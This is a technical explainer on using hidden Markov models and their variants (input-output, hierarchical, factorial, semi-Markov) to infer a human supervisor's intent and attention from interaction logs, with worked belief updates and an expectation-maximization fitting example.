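# Inferring a Person's Hidden Intent and Attention from Their Actions to Guide an Autonomous Agent

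## What does it mean to infer a hidden human state from actions?

Inferring a hidden human state means using a person's visible actions to estimate something no sensor records, such as what they are trying to do or whether they are paying attention. This problem arises wherever a person and a machine share control of a task. For example, a patient may move a robotic arm with faint muscle signals while software completes the reach, or an operator may supervise several drones that mostly fly themselves. The machine has little information beyond the person's commands, but the right next action often depends on what the person meant by those commands or why they gave none.

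Engineers call the first case shared autonomy, the blending of human and machine control towards a common goal. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, call intent inference fundamental to it, because a system that can estimate a goal can help without waiting for an explicit command. The drone operator's job is supervisory control. Following the engineer Thomas Sheridan, Boussemart and Cummings (2011), in *Predictive models of human supervisory control behavioral patterns using hidden semi-Markov models*, define this as work in which people interact only intermittently with a computer connected to the process being controlled. In both settings, one family of methods treats the person's intent and attention as quantities that change over time, fits a probabilistic description of them (a human model)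 to records of past interaction, and has the machine act on the resulting estimate.

### The delivery robot

Suppose a person supervises a delivery robot in a stockroom. The person wants the parcel to go to one of two shelves, A or B, and may change their mind while the robot is on its way, perhaps because one shelf turns out to be full. They are either watching the robot or distracted. At each step, say once a second, the robot drives a little further and registers whether the person steers it towards A, steers it towards B, or does nothing.

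Most of the time the person does nothing. Boussemart and Cummings describe supervisory work in general as happening inside the operator's head, apart from the occasional button press. The robot therefore often has to interpret silence, which is ambiguous. If the robot is heading for A and the person is watching, the lack of a correction is decent evidence that they want A. If the person is reading a message on their phone, the lack of a correction is no evidence of whether they want A.

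A robot that tracks only intent has to give silence one fixed meaning. If it treats silence as consent, it wrongly grows steadily more confident while its supervisor is looking away. If it treats silence as meaningless, it ignores the evidence in an attentive supervisor's silence and has to stop and ask far too often. A robot that also models attention can weigh silence by how likely it is that the person was watching. It can also infer attention from actions, since a sudden steer towards B is evidence that the person is watching as well as evidence about the shelf.

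### The hidden Markov model

Inference starts from an interaction log, a time-ordered record of the situation, the robot's actions and the person's actions. The person's intent and attention are hidden (or latent) states, variables that affect what the person does but do not appear in the log.

The standard model for such data is the hidden Markov model, or HMM. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe it in *Speech and Language Processing*, an HMM has a list of hidden states, a starting probability for each, and two tables. One table contains the transition probabilities, which are the chances of moving from each hidden state to each other one, or staying in the same one, at each step. The other contains the emission probabilities, which are the chances of each observation given the hidden state. The delivery robot's supervisor has four hidden states (wants A and watching, wants A and distracted,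 wants B and watching, wants B and distracted), and there are three possible observations. Since the starting probabilities and each row of the tables must sum to one, the model's full description of this person has 23 free numbers.

Two independence assumptions keep the tables this small. One is the Markov assumption, that the next hidden state depends only on the current one. Under this assumption, a supervisor who has been distracted for five minutes is exactly as likely to look up in the next second as one who looked away a moment ago. Boussemart and Cummings consider this a defect for time-critical work, because it forces the time spent in each state to follow a geometric distribution. They instead use the hidden semi-Markov model, which describes durations explicitly but needs many more parameters.

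The other assumption, output independence, is that an observation depends only on the hidden state at that moment and not on earlier observations. But people who have just corrected a robot often wait to see whether it responds. A modeller can account for this by adding a state such as "has just corrected", but the model then needs larger tables and more data to fill them. Neither assumption is true of people, so the practical issue is how much error they cause in a given task.

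### Updating the belief

Given the two tables, the robot can keep a belief, its current probability distribution over the person's hidden states, and revise it at every step. Write b(x) for the old belief in hidden state x, y for the new observation, and b′(x′) for the new belief in state x′. Then

b′(x′) = P(y | x′) · Σₓ P(x′ | x) b(x) ÷ P(y)

This is the filtering update. The sum on the right is the prediction step, which applies the transition probabilities to the old belief to allow for the chance that the person has changed their mind or looked away since the last step. The factor P(y | x′) then weights each state by how likely it was to produce what the robot just observed. Dividing by P(y), the total of the weighted values over all states, normalises the result so that the probabilities sum to one.

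Jurafsky and Martin use an example from the computer scientist Jason Eisner, in which a summer's weather must be inferred from a diary that lists only how many ice creams its writer ate each day. The hidden state is whether a day was hot or cold. In their model, the first day is hot with probability 0.8, and a hot day is followed by another hot day with probability 0.6. The writer eats three ice creams with probability 0.4 on a hot day and 0.1 on a cold one. If the first entry is three ice creams, the weights are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for hot and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for cold, which normalise to a 94 percent belief that the day was hot. The second entry is one ice cream. After accounting for how the weather changes between days, the model gives a belief of about 37 percent that the second day was hot. This is higher than one ice cream alone might suggest, because the estimate also uses the evidence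 from the day before.

The update also takes little computation. A hundred steps of the delivery robot's log are compatible with 4¹⁰⁰ different histories of intent and attention, too many to list. The recursion accounts for all of them, and the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the log and the square of the number of states.

The robot keeps a whole distribution rather than just its best guess because how it should act depends on how sure it is. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, argue that an agent must account for its own degree of uncertainty to act well. The robot's best guess is shelf A whether its belief in shelf A is 55 percent or 99 percent, but slowing down or asking is worthwhile only at 55 percent. If the model is correct, the robot needs to store only this belief distribution, because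 the rest of the log adds nothing about the person's present state.

Filtering uses only the past, because an agent can't see later actions while it is acting. An analyst who reads the log the next day can use those too. If the person pulled the robot towards B at step 12, their inaction at step 10, when the robot was already well on its way to A, looks much more like inattention than it did at the time. The HMM has separate algorithms for this retrospective analysis, and they give better results than a live robot could achieve.

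### The robot's own actions

The model of the person so far leaves out the robot. In a plain HMM, the probability that a watching person who wants A does nothing is a single number. This probability should be high while the robot drives towards A and low while it drives towards B. A single number averages the two situations and so loses the difference that makes the person's inaction informative.

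The remedy is the input-output HMM, in which both the transition and the emission probabilities depend on a recorded input. Bengio and Frasconi, in *An Input Output HMM Architecture*, introduced it as a way to learn mappings from one sequence to another, and tried it out on formal grammars rather than on people. The structure carries over directly all the same. The input u is the robot's latest action, the output is the person's response, and the filtering update becomes

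b′(x′) = P(y | x′, u) · Σₓ P(x′ | x, u) b(x) ÷ P(y | u)

Without inputs, the model reduces to an ordinary HMM. The inputs let the transitions express influences that an ordinary HMM has to ignore. For example, a chime may bring a distracted supervisor back to the task, and a long run without errors may let their attention drift.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example in which an uneventful observation greatly changes a robot's belief once the robot takes its own actions into account. The robot is in one of four cells in a row. It would recognise the third cell, which is the goal, but the other three look identical. Each move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the opposite way. The robot starts with a belief of one third for each of the three ordinary cells. It moves east twice and does not see the goal after either move. Its belief that it is in the easternmost cell is now 74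 percent, because two moves east from either of the other cells would very probably have taken it to the goal. The evidence comes from combining what the robot did with what it did not see, and a supervisor's silence can be interpreted in the same way.

An input-output HMM describes how a person responds to an agent's actions, but it does not specify which actions the agent should take. Adding a reward for each combination of state and action, and letting the agent choose its actions, turns the model into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The solution to a POMDP is a policy that assigns an action to every belief about the hidden state. Under such a policy, the agent can choose an action for the information it provides. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that slows at a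 junction to find out what other road users intend.

### Passing states and lasting preferences

Much work on learning from people tries to infer something stable, such as a customer's standing wish to have fragile goods on the low shelves. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals or rewards from observed behaviour, usually has this kind of target. In the delivery robot example, however, a person's intent and attention can change several times in one session, and the mathematics differs in one important respect.

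A fixed preference is the special case of an HMM in which every state leads only to itself. The prediction step then leaves the estimate unchanged, and old evidence never loses weight. If steering is an equally reliable sign for either shelf, a person who has steered towards A ten times must steer towards B ten times before the estimate returns to where it began. That is sensible for a lasting preference, but not for someone who has just noticed that shelf A is full. Allowing some probability of switching between states makes old evidence fade. If the chance of a change of mind is 5 percent per step in either direction, the predicted probability that the person will still want A at the next step cannot exceed 95 percent, however often they have steered towards A, and a few firm steers towards B will overturn it. But if the chance of switching is set too high, the robot's estimate drifts away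 from a wish that the person still holds.

A working system involves both kinds of estimation. The designer first estimates the transition and emission probabilities from logs, typically by expectation-maximization, and treats them as fixed facts about how people behave. The filter then re-estimates intent and attention at every step.

### Where the idea comes from

Attempts to infer an operator's intentions from their recorded actions go back at least to the 1980s, and the early ones did not rely on HMMs. *OFMspert* (Rubin, Jones and Mitchell, 1988) proposed an expert system to assist the supervisor of a complex system. The expert system belongs to the tradition of plan recognition, which explains an observed action by finding a plan that the action would serve. Its designers modeled the operator's job by hand, and the program linked each action to the tasks, plans and goals in that model.

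*Human-Computer Interaction in Distributed Supervisory Control Tasks* (Mitchell, 1989) compares a program's interpretations of an operator's actions with a human expert's in a simulated NASA satellite control centre. The two agreed every time the operator issued a command to configure equipment, but only 16.7 percent of the time when the operator asked to see the page of pending events. A plausible reason is that a configuration command has one obvious purpose, whereas people look at a page of information for many reasons. When an action could have several purposes, assigning a probability to each suits the situation better than choosing a single best explanation.

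Pentland and Liu (1999), in *Modeling and Prediction of Human Behavior*, applied the probabilistic approach to driving. They described a driver's behaviour as a set of continuous motion models, with a Markov chain that governs the switches between them. They predicted drivers' next actions a few seconds ahead from their first preparatory movements, with 95 percent accuracy. Driving is a favourable test, though, because a driver's hands and feet produce a constant stream of data. Boussemart and Cummings applied the same family of models to operators of unmanned vehicles, whose logs are much sparser.

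Other methods are now used alongside hidden Markov models. Farhadi and colleagues say that probabilistic filters are easy to interpret but depend heavily on accurate models and starting assumptions. Deep neural networks can be very accurate with enough training data, but they perform poorly on intents missing from that data.

In the work of Boussemart and Cummings, an "operator state" is a cluster of actions that tend to occur together, and its label is the analyst's interpretation. For instance, selecting a vehicle and moving its waypoints might form a cluster that the analyst labels "replanning". Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, make a similar point about workload, trust, vigilance and boredom, which engineers understand well enough in ordinary language but find hard to define precisely or measure directly. They defend such variables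 as useful for design despite their controversial status. The delivery robot's "watching" deserves the same caution, because in the model it is only the state in which the person's steering depends on where the robot is going.

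## How are intent, attention and feedback combined in one hierarchical model?

The four-state model of the delivery robot's supervisor combines intent and attention by listing every pairing of the two. This works for two shelves and two levels of attention, but the list soon becomes unwieldy with more variables. It also doesn't represent how a person doing real work carries out a task through smaller steps.

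Modellers stack hidden states in levels when one governs another, as a task governs its subtasks. If each state can change without the other, as attention can change while intent stays the same, they model the states in parallel. A model of a supervisor usually needs both structures, with levels for what the person wants, a separate chain for whether they are watching, and actions and feedback that depend on intent and attention.

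### Stacking goals in levels

*The Hierarchical Hidden Markov Model* (Fine, Singer and Tishby, 1998) introduced a stacked version of the hidden Markov model (HMM) for text and cursive handwriting, where patterns occur at several lengths at once. In a hierarchical HMM, a hidden state can contain a smaller HMM. Only the lowest states, called production states, produce observations. The states above them, called internal states, activate the states below. In the stockroom, the task "put the parcel on shelf A" might contain the subtasks "guide the robot" and "check the drop", and "guide the robot" might contain the production states "steer" and "wait".

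The model generates behaviour from the top down, using vertical transitions to move from a task to a subtask within it, and then to a production state within that subtask. The production state produces one observation, such as a steer towards A, and the model then makes a horizontal transition to another state on the same level, such as "wait". Every level below the top has an end state. When "guide the robot" reaches its end state, control returns to the level above, where the model makes a horizontal transition to the subtask "check the drop", which starts a new run of actions.

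In *Linear Time Inference in Hierarchical HMMs*, Murphy and Paskin (2001) rewrote this process as a set of variables for each time step. Each level has one variable for its current state and one termination flag, a yes-or-no variable that turns on when that level has finished. A state can change only if the flag on the level below is on. If its own level has finished too, the next state comes from the starting probabilities set by the level above. Otherwise it comes from the ordinary transition probabilities. The flags therefore prevent the modelled supervisor from moving on to the next parcel until the current subtask has ended. A modeller who expects interruptions must give the lower levels some chance of ending at any time step.

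Any hierarchical HMM can be flattened into an ordinary one by creating a hidden state for each legal combination of task, subtask and production state. The hierarchy then constrains the flat model's transition probabilities. Suppose "guide the robot" ends after a given step with probability 0.1, the next task is "check the drop" with probability 0.6, and checking begins with opening the camera view with probability 0.5. The flat model's probability of moving from guiding to the camera view must then be 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03, whereas in an unconstrained HMM it could take any value. Flattening also duplicates anything that two tasks share. If the supervisor guides the robot in the same way to either shelf, a hierarchical model can describe guiding once, but the flat model needs a copy for each shelf. Murphy and Paskin regard the ability to reuse shared parts as the hierarchy's main advantage.

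Their version is also much faster. Dambreville (2004), in *Learning a Machine for the Decision in a Partially Observable Markov Universe*, gives the running time as roughly T³Qᴸ for the original algorithm and TQ²ᴸ for the later one, where T is the number of time steps and L is the number of levels, each with Q states. For a log of 1,000 steps and three levels of four states, the original needs about 64 billion operations and the later one about 4 million. The running time still grows exponentially with the number of levels, so exact inference is practical only for hierarchies with few levels.

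In *Hierarchical Model of Human Guidance Performance Based on Interaction Patterns in Behavior*, Mettler and Kong (2012) built a two-level model of how people fly a miniature remote-controlled helicopter around obstacles. The upper level consists of subgoals, the points where different routes merge. The lower level has three control modes, for starting, coasting and approaching. The recorded flights supported the lower level well but covered too few scenarios to learn how pilots order their subgoals, so the researchers assumed that pilots order them optimally. Upper levels often lack data, because a log contains far fewer changes of subgoal than movements of the controls.

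### Choosing the next step from the situation

In a hierarchical HMM, the next subtask depends on the previous one, but people also choose subtasks based on their situation. *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model* (Bui, Venkatesh and West, 2002) includes the situation by building the model from policies, which are rules that give the probability of each choice in each state of the world. A high-level policy selects a lower-level one, which runs until it reaches one of its possible stopping points. The high-level policy then chooses again based on the current state of the world. Murphy and Paskin show that this abstract HMM is a hierarchical HMM with a world state added and the horizontal transitions removed.

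The abstract HMM explains why a person's behaviour can look inconsistent to an observer who sees only the situation. Two supervisors may see the robot at the same junction and steer it in opposite directions because they have different subgoals. Each policy in the hierarchy depends only on the current state of the world, but the person's next move also depends on the current subgoal, which is hidden.

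Bui and colleagues tested the model on people walking through a corridor, a laboratory and two offices, tracked by six fixed cameras. When one person stopped beside a computer, the system at first gave equal probability to "using it" and "passing through", then settled on "using it" as the person stayed there. Because the hand-built hierarchy had only one mid-level policy for everything people did in the laboratory, the system's estimate of which exit this person would eventually take hardly changed while they were in there, whatever they did.

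The abstract HMM has two restrictions that matter for supervisory work. It allows only one top-level policy at a time, so it can't represent a person who alternates between two jobs. It also assumes that people know the current state of the world and choose each step based on it, but a distracted supervisor may keep steering towards shelf A because they haven't noticed that it is full.

### Running attention alongside intent

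Attention does not fit naturally into the stack, because a person can look away during any subtask, and looking away does not complete it. If attention were the top level, the person's intent would have to end and restart each time they looked away, and if it were below the subtasks, attention itself would restart with every new subtask.

A factorial HMM avoids both problems by splitting the hidden state into separate variables, or factors. Each factor changes in parallel as its own chain, and the observations depend on all the chains together. One chain can represent whether the supervisor wants A or B, and another whether they are watching.

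Agent Markov Models apply the idea to people who act on a changing world. Unhelkar (2020), in *Effective Information Sharing for Human-Robot Collaboration*, presents the original Agent Markov Model as a way for a robot's developer to describe a human teammate by combining data with expert knowledge. The person's action depends on the recorded situation and on one hidden state. Orlov-Savko, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Factorial Agent Markov Model*, replaced that single state with a list x of several factors, such as workload and preference. Their model gives a sequence of situations s, actions a and hidden factors x the probability

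b(x₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, xₜ) · T_s(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · T_x(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

Here b gives the starting probabilities of the hidden factors, and π is the person's policy, which gives the probability of each action given the situation and the hidden factors. T_s describes how actions change the world, and T_x describes how the hidden factors change. The policy is only a set of probabilities, so the model does not assume that people act rationally.

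The motivating example is a pedestrian walking to catch a bus. A self-driving car can see where the pedestrian is, but not which of two bus stops they prefer or which side of the road they like to walk on. Orlov-Savko and colleagues tested the model in three synthetic domains, where it predicted behaviour as well as or better than three alternatives, including the one-factor Agent Markov Model. The simulated agents had exactly the hidden factors they were programmed with, so the tests are evidence that the method can learn from several hidden factors when they exist, but not that human behaviour comes from such distinct factors.

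### One model for intent, attention, action and feedback

The same approach gives a compact model of the delivery robot's supervisor. Suppose the robot now has two buttons, "good" and "bad", for feedback. Write g for intent, w for attention, s for the situation, u for the robot's latest action, a for the person's steering and f for their feedback. One step of the model is then

P(gₜ, wₜ, aₜ, fₜ | gₜ₋₁, wₜ₋₁, sₜ, uₜ) = P(gₜ | gₜ₋₁, sₜ) · P(wₜ | wₜ₋₁, uₜ) · P(aₜ | gₜ, wₜ, sₜ, uₜ) · P(fₜ | gₜ, wₜ, sₜ, uₜ)

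The probability of a whole log is the product of the probabilities of these steps, with starting probabilities for g and w at the first step. The product also includes factors for how the situation changes and how the robot chooses its actions. These factors do not depend on the hidden states, because the supervisor's thoughts affect the stockroom only through the supervisor's actions. The factors therefore cancel when the robot computes its belief.

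In a diagram of the model, an arrow runs to each variable from every variable it is conditioned on. One variable can directly influence another only if an arrow runs from the first to the second.

| Term | What it allows | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| P(gₜ \| gₜ₋₁, sₜ) | Intent tends to persist, but a full shelf can change it. | Attention affects changes of mind. A distracted person reacts to a full shelf as readily as a watching one. |
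| P(wₜ \| wₜ₋₁, uₜ) | Attention tends to persist, but a chime from the robot can change it. | People watch more closely when they care more about where the parcel goes. |
| P(aₜ \| gₜ, wₜ, sₜ, uₜ) | Steering depends on what the person wants, whether they are watching, and what the robot is doing. | Having just steered makes a person more likely to wait. |
| P(fₜ \| gₜ, wₜ, sₜ, uₜ) | A watching person judges the robot's action against their own intent. | Steering leaves the person less able to press a button in the same second. |

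The first omission is wrong for this task because a person has to look at the shelf to learn that it is full. Adding wₜ₋₁ to the first term fixes this but makes the table larger. A modeller could also add a third hidden chain for readiness to give feedback, because some people watch closely but never press a button.

The model becomes hierarchical when a stack containing a task, a subtask and their termination flags replaces the single intent variable g. The rules of the hierarchical or abstract HMM then replace the first term. Robots use this kind of stack in hierarchical intention tracking, which estimates a person's overall goal and immediate subgoal together. The attention chain runs in parallel with the stack and does not interrupt it.

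### A worked belief update

The smallest version of this model has two intents and two levels of attention, and leaves out feedback, the situation and the robot's own actions. Suppose the supervisor behaves as follows.

| | Steers to the intended shelf | Steers to the other shelf | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Distracted | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

From one second to the next, intent stays the same with probability 0.95. A watching person keeps watching with probability 0.9, and a distracted person stays distracted with probability 0.8. The robot starts with no information about which shelf the person wants and assigns probability 0.8 to the person watching. It observes "nothing", then "steers to A".

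| Hidden state | Start | Weighted by "nothing" | Belief | After transition | Weighted by "steers to A" | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, watching | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.1925 | 0.726 |
| A, distracted | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.0225 | 0.085 |
| B, watching | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.0275 | 0.104 |
| B, distracted | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.0225 | 0.085 |
| Total | 1 | 0.32 | 1 | 1 | 0.265 | 1 |

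The first observation is "nothing", so the robot multiplies its starting belief in each state by the probability of "nothing" in that state. Both watching states give 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.08, and both distracted states give 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08. Dividing each by the total of 0.32 gives 0.25. The silence has lowered the belief that the person is watching from 0.8 to 0.5 and left the two intents equally likely.

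In the transition step, the probability that the person is watching one second later is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, where 0.9 is the chance that a watching person keeps watching and 0.2 is the chance that a distracted person looks up. Intents A and B remain equally likely, because a switch from A to B is as likely as one from B to A. Each watching state therefore has probability 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275, and each distracted state has probability 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225.

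**The second observation** is "steers to A", which has probability 0.7 if the person wants A and is watching, and 0.1 in each of the other three states. The weights are 0.275 × 0.7 = 0.1925, 0.225 × 0.1 = 0.0225, 0.275 × 0.1 = 0.0275 and 0.225 × 0.1 = 0.0225, which add up to 0.265. The belief that the person wants A is now (0.1925 + 0.0225) ÷ 0.265, or about 0.81. The belief that they are watching is (0.1925 + 0.0275) ÷ 0.265, or about 0.83.

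The earlier silence led the robot to give the steer a little less weight. If the robot had recorded no observation at all in the first second, it would have assigned a higher probability to the person watching, and the same steer would have raised its belief in A to about 0.85.

Now suppose the person does nothing for another second. The transition first lowers the belief in A to 0.78, to allow for a change of mind. The silence then lowers it to 0.72, because it makes it more likely that the person was already distracted a second earlier, when they appeared to steer towards A, and a distracted person's steer is no evidence of their intent. The silence affects the belief only in this indirect way, since in this model "nothing" is equally likely whichever shelf the person wants.

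The robot can draw this inference only because it stores the probability of each combination of intent and attention. After the steer, it assigns probability 0.90 to the person watching if they want A, but only 0.55 if they want B. Intent and attention were independent before the robot observed the steer, and the observation made them dependent. *Explicit-Duration Markov Switching Models* (Chiappa, 2014) explains the general rule that observing a collider, a variable affected by two others, can make its causes dependent.

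The simplified table also ignores that a watching person's silence is evidence of what they want. Suppose the robot starts out heading for A, and a watching person does nothing with probability 0.6 if they want A and 0.2 if they want B. The same first silence would then raise the belief that they want A from 0.5 to 0.67.

### How the number of states grows

Storing every combination takes rapidly more memory as hidden variables are added. Ten shelves, three levels of attention and two levels of readiness to give feedback make 60 joint states. Two more yes-or-no variables, for fatigue and trust, bring the total to 240. In general, K hidden variables with m values each have mᴷ combinations.

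Separate chains keep the model's description small because each needs only its own transition table, but they do not shrink the exact belief. The observations link the chains, as in the example, and Bui and colleagues note that the size of the belief grows exponentially with the number of chains. The learning algorithm for the Factorial Agent Markov Model also sums over every combination of hidden factors at each step.

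Larger models therefore need approximations. Some methods keep only the most probable combinations, and others represent the belief by random samples. Bui and colleagues combined sampling with exact calculation, in a method whose computation grows only linearly with the number of levels in a stack. On their camera data, it was about five times as efficient as plain sampling. A cruder approximation treats the chains as independent after every step. In the delivery example, this would leave the belief in A at 0.78 after the final silence, because the robot would have discarded the dependence between the chains that lowered it to 0.72.

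### How long each state lasts

The worked example's remaining weakness is how it treats time. In an ordinary HMM, a state that persists with probability p lasts exactly d steps with probability pᵈ⁻¹(1 − p), because the person must stay d − 1 times and then leave. This is the geometric distribution that Boussemart and Cummings criticise, and its most probable duration is always one step. The supervisor's distractions persist with probability 0.8, so they last five seconds on average. Under the model, however, the most common length is one second, at 20 percent, and about 11 percent of distractions last longer than ten seconds. But reading a short message probably takes several seconds and rarely just one.

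One remedy, described by Chiappa, keeps the ordinary HMM but replaces a state with a row of identical copies that the person must pass through in order. Suppose "distracted" becomes three copies, each persisting with probability 0.4. The average distraction still lasts five seconds, but none is shorter than three seconds, the most common length is four, and only about 1 percent last longer than ten. This change raises the number of joint states in the delivery example from four to eight.

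On entering a state, a hidden semi-Markov model draws a duration from that state's own distribution, stays there until the time runs out, and then moves to a new state (*Bayesian Nonparametric Hidden Semi-Markov Models*, 2012). The modeller can choose a distribution that suits the behaviour. *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026) compares three options, two of them standard formulas and one with a separate probability for each possible duration. If every state's durations follow a geometric distribution, the model is an ordinary HMM.

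Murphy and Paskin point out that this, too, is a hierarchical HMM. It has two levels, and the lower one is a counter that turns on its termination flag when the time is up. A robot running in real time can instead count up from the start of a state, so that its belief covers possibilities such as "distracted for four seconds". The probability that the person looks up can then depend on how long they have been looking away.

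Intent and attention need separate duration counters. If a model combined them into four joint states with one duration each, every change of intent would also reset the count of how long the person has been distracted.

Explicit durations also require more computation. *Bayesian Nonparametric Hidden Semi-Markov Models* shows that, for a log of T steps and N states, the number of operations grows in proportion to T²N + TN², compared with TN² for an ordinary HMM. With 1,000 steps and four states, that is about 4 million operations against 16,000, although a cap on the longest possible duration reduces the difference. If a log starts in the middle of a distraction, the model also needs a separate distribution for the time remaining, which an ordinary HMM does not need because of its Markov assumption.

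## How is the model fitted to logs of people and machines interacting?

The belief updates so far used invented probabilities, but a real system has to estimate its probabilities from an interaction log. If the log recorded when the supervisor was watching, the modeller could estimate the probability that a distracted supervisor looks up in a given second by dividing the number of times they looked up by the number of seconds they spent distracted. But the log contains only actions and situations, so the modeller has to estimate the hidden states and the probabilities together.

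### Preparing the log

A series of MIT studies shows every step from raw clicks to a fitted model. *Supervised vs Unsupervised Learning for Operator State Modeling in Unmanned Vehicle Settings* (Boussemart, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) used records from 49 people who each spent ten minutes supervising a simulated team of drones and underwater vehicles. The vehicles travelled to their targets on their own, while the operator steered them around threat areas that appeared on the map, corrected poor choices by an automated planner, and searched camera images for objects. The simulator logged about 3,500 events, or 71 per person.

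A raw click has too many possible values to go into a table of probabilities, so the researchers sorted the clicks into a grid. The four rows are the vehicle types (medium-altitude drones, high-altitude drones, underwater vehicles, and all vehicles together). The six columns are the operations, such as selecting a vehicle on the map, adding or deleting a waypoint, changing a goal, or starting an image search. Each event becomes one of 24 symbols. Boussemart (2011) concedes in *Predictive Models of Procedural Human Supervisory Control Behavior* that the choice of rows is subjective. This choice matters a great deal because a model cannot recover distinctions lost in the coding.

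Recording more kinds of data can also make a model's predictions worse. In a second task, ten students paired missiles with missions while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Boussemart found that a model fitted to the clicks alone predicted the next event correctly about 81 percent of the time, while a model fitted to both clicks and gaze predicted only about 10 percent of the clicks. He attributes this to noise in the gaze data. Another likely reason is that the combined log held 7,550 gaze records and only 2,050 clicks, so the fitted model mostly described where people looked.

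The modeller must also decide what counts as a step. If each event is a step, a transition probability is the chance of a change between one click and the next, whether they are a second or a minute apart, and the log no longer records silence. The delivery robot would then lose most of its evidence about attention. Fixed time steps record silence as an observation but make the log longer. Boussemart and Cummings chose half-second steps because no more than two events ever fell in the same second. This turned 3,420 events into 54,368 time steps, nearly all of them empty.

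Next, the modeller separates inputs from outputs. For the delivery robot, the inputs are the situation and the robot's latest action, and the outputs are the person's steering and button presses. An input has to be something the person could have reacted to. If the person steers towards B and the robot turns within the same second, logging that turn as the input will make the person appear to have agreed with a turn they caused. The MIT models have no inputs, so a new threat area affects them only through the clicks that follow it.

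Some people's logs have to be left out of the fitting and used to test the model. Boussemart and Cummings fitted each model to logs from 46 people and held out those of three others. Holding out random stretches of everyone's log would be a weaker test, because the model would already have been fitted to the habits of the people it was tested on.

### Expectation-maximization

Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a guess at the probabilities and alternates two steps. The expectation step uses the current probabilities to estimate how likely each hidden state was at each moment. The maximization step treats those estimates as fractional counts and recomputes the probabilities from them. For HMMs, this procedure is called the Baum-Welch algorithm.

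Write b(i) for the starting probability of hidden state i, A(i, j) for the probability of moving from i to j, and E(i, y) for the probability of observation y in state i. The log contains observations y₁ to y_T. The forward pass computes αₜ(i), the joint probability of everything observed up to step t and of being in state i at that step:

α₁(i) = b(i) · E(i, y₁)

αₜ₊₁(j) = E(j, yₜ₊₁) · Σᵢ αₜ(i) · A(i, j)

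This is the filtering update without the final division, so rescaling the α values at any step to sum to one gives the belief at that step. The sum of the α values at the last step, L = Σᵢ α_T(i), is the likelihood, the probability of the whole log under the model.

The backward pass runs from the end of the log to the beginning. It computes βₜ(i), the probability of everything observed after step t if the person was in state i at step t:

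β_T(i) = 1

βₜ(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · E(j, yₜ₊₁) · βₜ₊₁(j)

Multiplying the two passes combines the evidence from before and after each step. The result is two posteriors. The first, γ, is the probability of being in state i at step t given the whole log, and the second, ξ, is the probability of moving from i to j between steps t and t + 1:

γₜ(i) = αₜ(i) · βₜ(i) ÷ L

ξₜ(i, j) = αₜ(i) · A(i, j) · E(j, yₜ₊₁) · βₜ₊₁(j) ÷ L

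The maximization step then does the counting that would have been easy with a complete log:

new b(i) = γ₁(i)

new A(i, j) = Σₜ ξₜ(i, j) ÷ Σₜ γₜ(i), summing over every step but the last

new E(i, y) = Σₜ γₜ(i) over the steps where yₜ = y ÷ Σₜ γₜ(i) over all steps

With many logs, b is the average of γ₁ over the logs, and the sums in the other two formulas run over all of them. Each round of EM raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, and the modeller stops when it no longer rises noticeably.

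In the delivery robot example, the first guess is the set of probabilities from the earlier worked update. The log covers three seconds, in which the supervisor does nothing, steers to A, and does nothing again.

| Second | Observation | Belief in "watching" at the time | Probability of "watching" given the whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 2 | Steers to A | 0.83 | 0.65 |
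| 3 | Nothing | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The person's steering in second 1 raises the estimated probability that they were watching then, and their inaction in second 2 lowers it for that second. The log contains an expected 0.57 + 0.65 + 0.47 = 1.69 seconds of watching, of which 0.57 + 0.47 = 1.04 fall in seconds with no action. The new probability that a watching person does nothing is 1.04 ÷ 1.69, or 0.62, up from a first guess of 0.2. Of the 1.22 expected watching seconds that are followed by another second in the log, 0.98 are followed by more watching, so the probability of continuing to watch falls from 0.9 to 0.80. Three seconds of data are too few to justify changes this large, but the same arithmetic gives steadier results with hundreds of logs.

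A cruder version of the expectation step finds the single most probable history of hidden states and counts from it as if it were true. Boussemart and colleagues warn that this can fail when the history is uncertain. In the example, this version would record the first second as entirely watching or entirely distracted, even though the evidence for each is nearly equal.

### Inputs and restarts

In an input-output HMM, each input u has its own pair of tables, and the two passes use the tables for whatever input the log records at that step. The re-estimation formulas stay the same except that each sum covers only the steps with that input:

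new A(i, j | u) = Σₜ ξₜ(i, j) ÷ Σₜ γₜ(i), over steps where uₜ₊₁ = u

new E(i, y | u) = Σₜ γₜ(i) over steps where uₜ = u and yₜ = y ÷ Σₜ γₜ(i) over steps where uₜ = u

Using a separate table for each input leaves less data to fit each one. If the robot has ten actions, each table gets about a tenth of the log on average, and a rare action such as sounding the chime may get almost none. A modeller can then replace the tables with a formula that shares information between similar inputs, such as a logistic regression, and fit it using γ and ξ as weights.

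EM converges to a local optimum, a set of probabilities that no small change improves, though a much better set may exist. The usual remedy is to run it from many random starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. Boussemart and Cummings used 10,000 starts for each size of model. The states need different starting probabilities, because two states that start with identical probabilities receive identical counts and stay identical. Starting values should also not be zero, because a transition with probability zero gets an expected count of zero in every round and stays at zero. Even the best of 10,000 starts is meaningful only if one model fits the log better than all others, which is not always the case.

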